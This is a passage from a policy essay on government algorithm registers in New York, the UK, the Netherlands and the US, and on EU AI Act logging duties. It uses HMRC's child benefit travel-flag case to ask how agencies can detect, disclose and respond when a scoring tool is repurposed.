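Several governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, which could help outsiders notice a new use. For New York City's list, the City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022) requires each agency to report a tool's name, purpose, data, supplier and start date every year, and to describe how it uses the output. Agencies must therefore report the action they take on a score, at least in outline, but don't have to report the threshold, the checks, the results or the reversals. They can't disclose anything that would interfere with an active investigation.

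The 2025 list has 86 tools, up from 55 the year before, from 19 of the 58 agencies that took part. After holding public sessions in libraries, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation added a field for a tool's autonomy. It has four levels, from "informative", where staff can ignore the output, to "fully autonomous", where the tool acts without them. If a tool lost a human check, its level could change, and readers of the list could see that. But the levels are broad and don't show what an output can lead to. The city's model for predicting severe harm to children is listed as "informative", but a spokesperson told The Markup that the reviews it leads to can end in a consultation with the agency's lawyers.

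The list is also slow to include tools already in use. The children's agency began using one of its tools in February 2025, and the tool appeared on the list in March 2026. HMRC's first rollout could have started and ended between two editions of such a list.

New York City relies on agencies to report their own tools and still has no complete inventory, according to a state audit described in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that the city has also not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias or for defining acceptable use. New York State's first inventory seems even less complete. Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, found that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had reported any AI that could directly affect the public.

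In Britain, central government departments must publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers a tool's purpose and its effect on decisions. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the government had published a record for every tool it had identified in its departments by March 2025. But according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026), a parliamentary committee noted in March 2026 that there were only 125 records and the responsible department knew some were missing. These statements can both be true because the government's target left out tools it had not identified and the public bodies attached to departments.

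Only 11 of the British records mentioned fraud. According to Computer Weekly (2026), just two of these date from 2026, both from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. There may be so few partly because the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets agencies withhold information that would hamper law enforcement or help people cheat. This is a fair reason to keep some cut-offs secret, because people who know that a rule catches absences of 12 weeks could come home after 11, but it is a weak reason to hide what action a flag can lead to or what officials check first. Nobody can evade a travel flag by knowing that an official will look at payroll records before stopping a payment.

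Entries in the Dutch national register are meant to describe a tool's purpose, its impact and the role of human staff. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems that government organisations had reported to it were in the register. Rotterdam's entry for its welfare model appeared only after the city had stopped using the model, because the register did not open until December 2022.

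US federal agencies have to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. The 2024 inventory also included questions about monitoring and appeals for tools that affect people's rights or safety, which brings it closer to recording how tools are used. But it covers only federal agencies, so it would omit the American benefits, sentencing and child-welfare systems described earlier, which states, counties and cities ran.

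A register that keeps only the latest version of each entry can hide a change of use. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* notes that Australia's central register of government AI statements publishes no version history. The tracker saves successive copies of the statements and compares the text. Any register could do this with little effort, and it would have preserved statements like the one about who sees the hotline score, which Allegheny County dropped from its web page. But comparing versions can't reveal a change that an agency never writes down, such as HMRC's unplanned longer look-back period.

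### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some monitoring of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for those used in benefits and criminal justice. Under Article 12, a system must be able to record events automatically while it runs. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 19 places a similar duty on the provider.

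The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces, and these must show who verified each match. Logs for other high-risk systems must help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but a benefits agency might satisfy this by recording when the software produced each score, without recording whose payments were stopped. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. HMRC confirmed most of its ineligible claims in January and February, so an agency working at that pace could delete its logs from August before it knew whether the flags were right.

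Providers must also collect data on how their systems perform after release. Users must monitor a system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. An agency that sees its harsher action as a success is unlikely to think it creates such a risk.

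Article 27 is more useful for detecting repurposing. Before first using most high-risk systems on the Act's list, a public body must assess the effect on people's rights. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system in its processes and how humans will oversee it, and the body must update the assessment if either changes. A benefits agency that dropped a check from that process would therefore have to revise a document it had already sent to a regulator. But the agency would have to recognise the change itself, and Article 27 wouldn't cover a simple matching rule like HMRC's.

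### Who acts on an alarm

HMRC dropped its early payroll check on purpose, so an alarm about missing checks would have alerted its managers to a decision their own staff had already made. Monitoring can correct a mistake that an agency wants to fix, but someone outside the agency has to be able to object to a change it chose.

The cross-government board that approved HMRC's use of travel data was well placed to monitor that use. It told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout. HMRC had decided to drop the check two months before final approval, but regarded the change as an internal matter. The board now asks agencies once a year to declare any changes. An annual declaration might have come too late for HMRC's first rollout, which opened all its cases within about three months. It also relies on agencies to recognise what counts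 as a change.

New York City has created an Office of Algorithmic Accountability with broader powers. *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) gives it the job of assessing tools before agencies use them, taking public complaints and carrying out corrective action. But critics quoted in City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) said the legislation doesn't set standards for use or criteria for audits. The city was due to open the office by June 2026. By August, the city had budgeted for six posts and announced little else. Six people would have to oversee at least 86 tools, so they would need agencies' logs to decide which ones to examine.

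Outside auditors can find problems that an agency has missed or would rather not discuss, but they usually find them late. The National Audit Office reported on the child benefit case in June 2026, almost eight months after HMRC had stopped opening cases, and state auditors took three years to follow up on their first findings about New York City. An auditor with permanent access to the usage log could look for missing checks every week.

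The people affected by a misused score are often the first to notice. HMRC learned about its problem from claimants' phone calls and from members of parliament, because families notice when a payment stops. When a score has a less visible effect, the agency has to tell people about it. A useful notice would explain that a flag led to the action, what the agency may use the flag for, and how to challenge it. A claimant who knew that a travel flag was only allowed to trigger a letter would recognise a suspension as a breach. An agency may need to delay the notice if it would warn someone under investigation, or if it might influence how a caseworker treats a family. Notice can't be the only safeguard, though, because many people never reply to official letters.

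The surest way to get a response to an alarm is to choose the response before the scheme starts and build it into the software. Cases above the weekly cap would wait. If the share of correct flags fell below the limit, the software would stop new suspensions until an outside body agreed to restart them. The agency could still send letters, because the alarm should stop only the harsher action and leave milder, approved uses of the score in place.

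Pausing the use of a score can reduce savings or put people at risk. HMRC opened almost no new cases between the end of October and March. It estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had expected from the scheme's first year. But it still expects the savings over five years to be broadly unchanged, which suggests that a benefits agency can afford to stop and check. A child-protection agency may not be able to pause safely. If its software suddenly withheld a hotline score, screeners could miss a child in danger, so after an alarm the agency should return them to the last procedure it tested and bring in extra staff to review the urgent reports.
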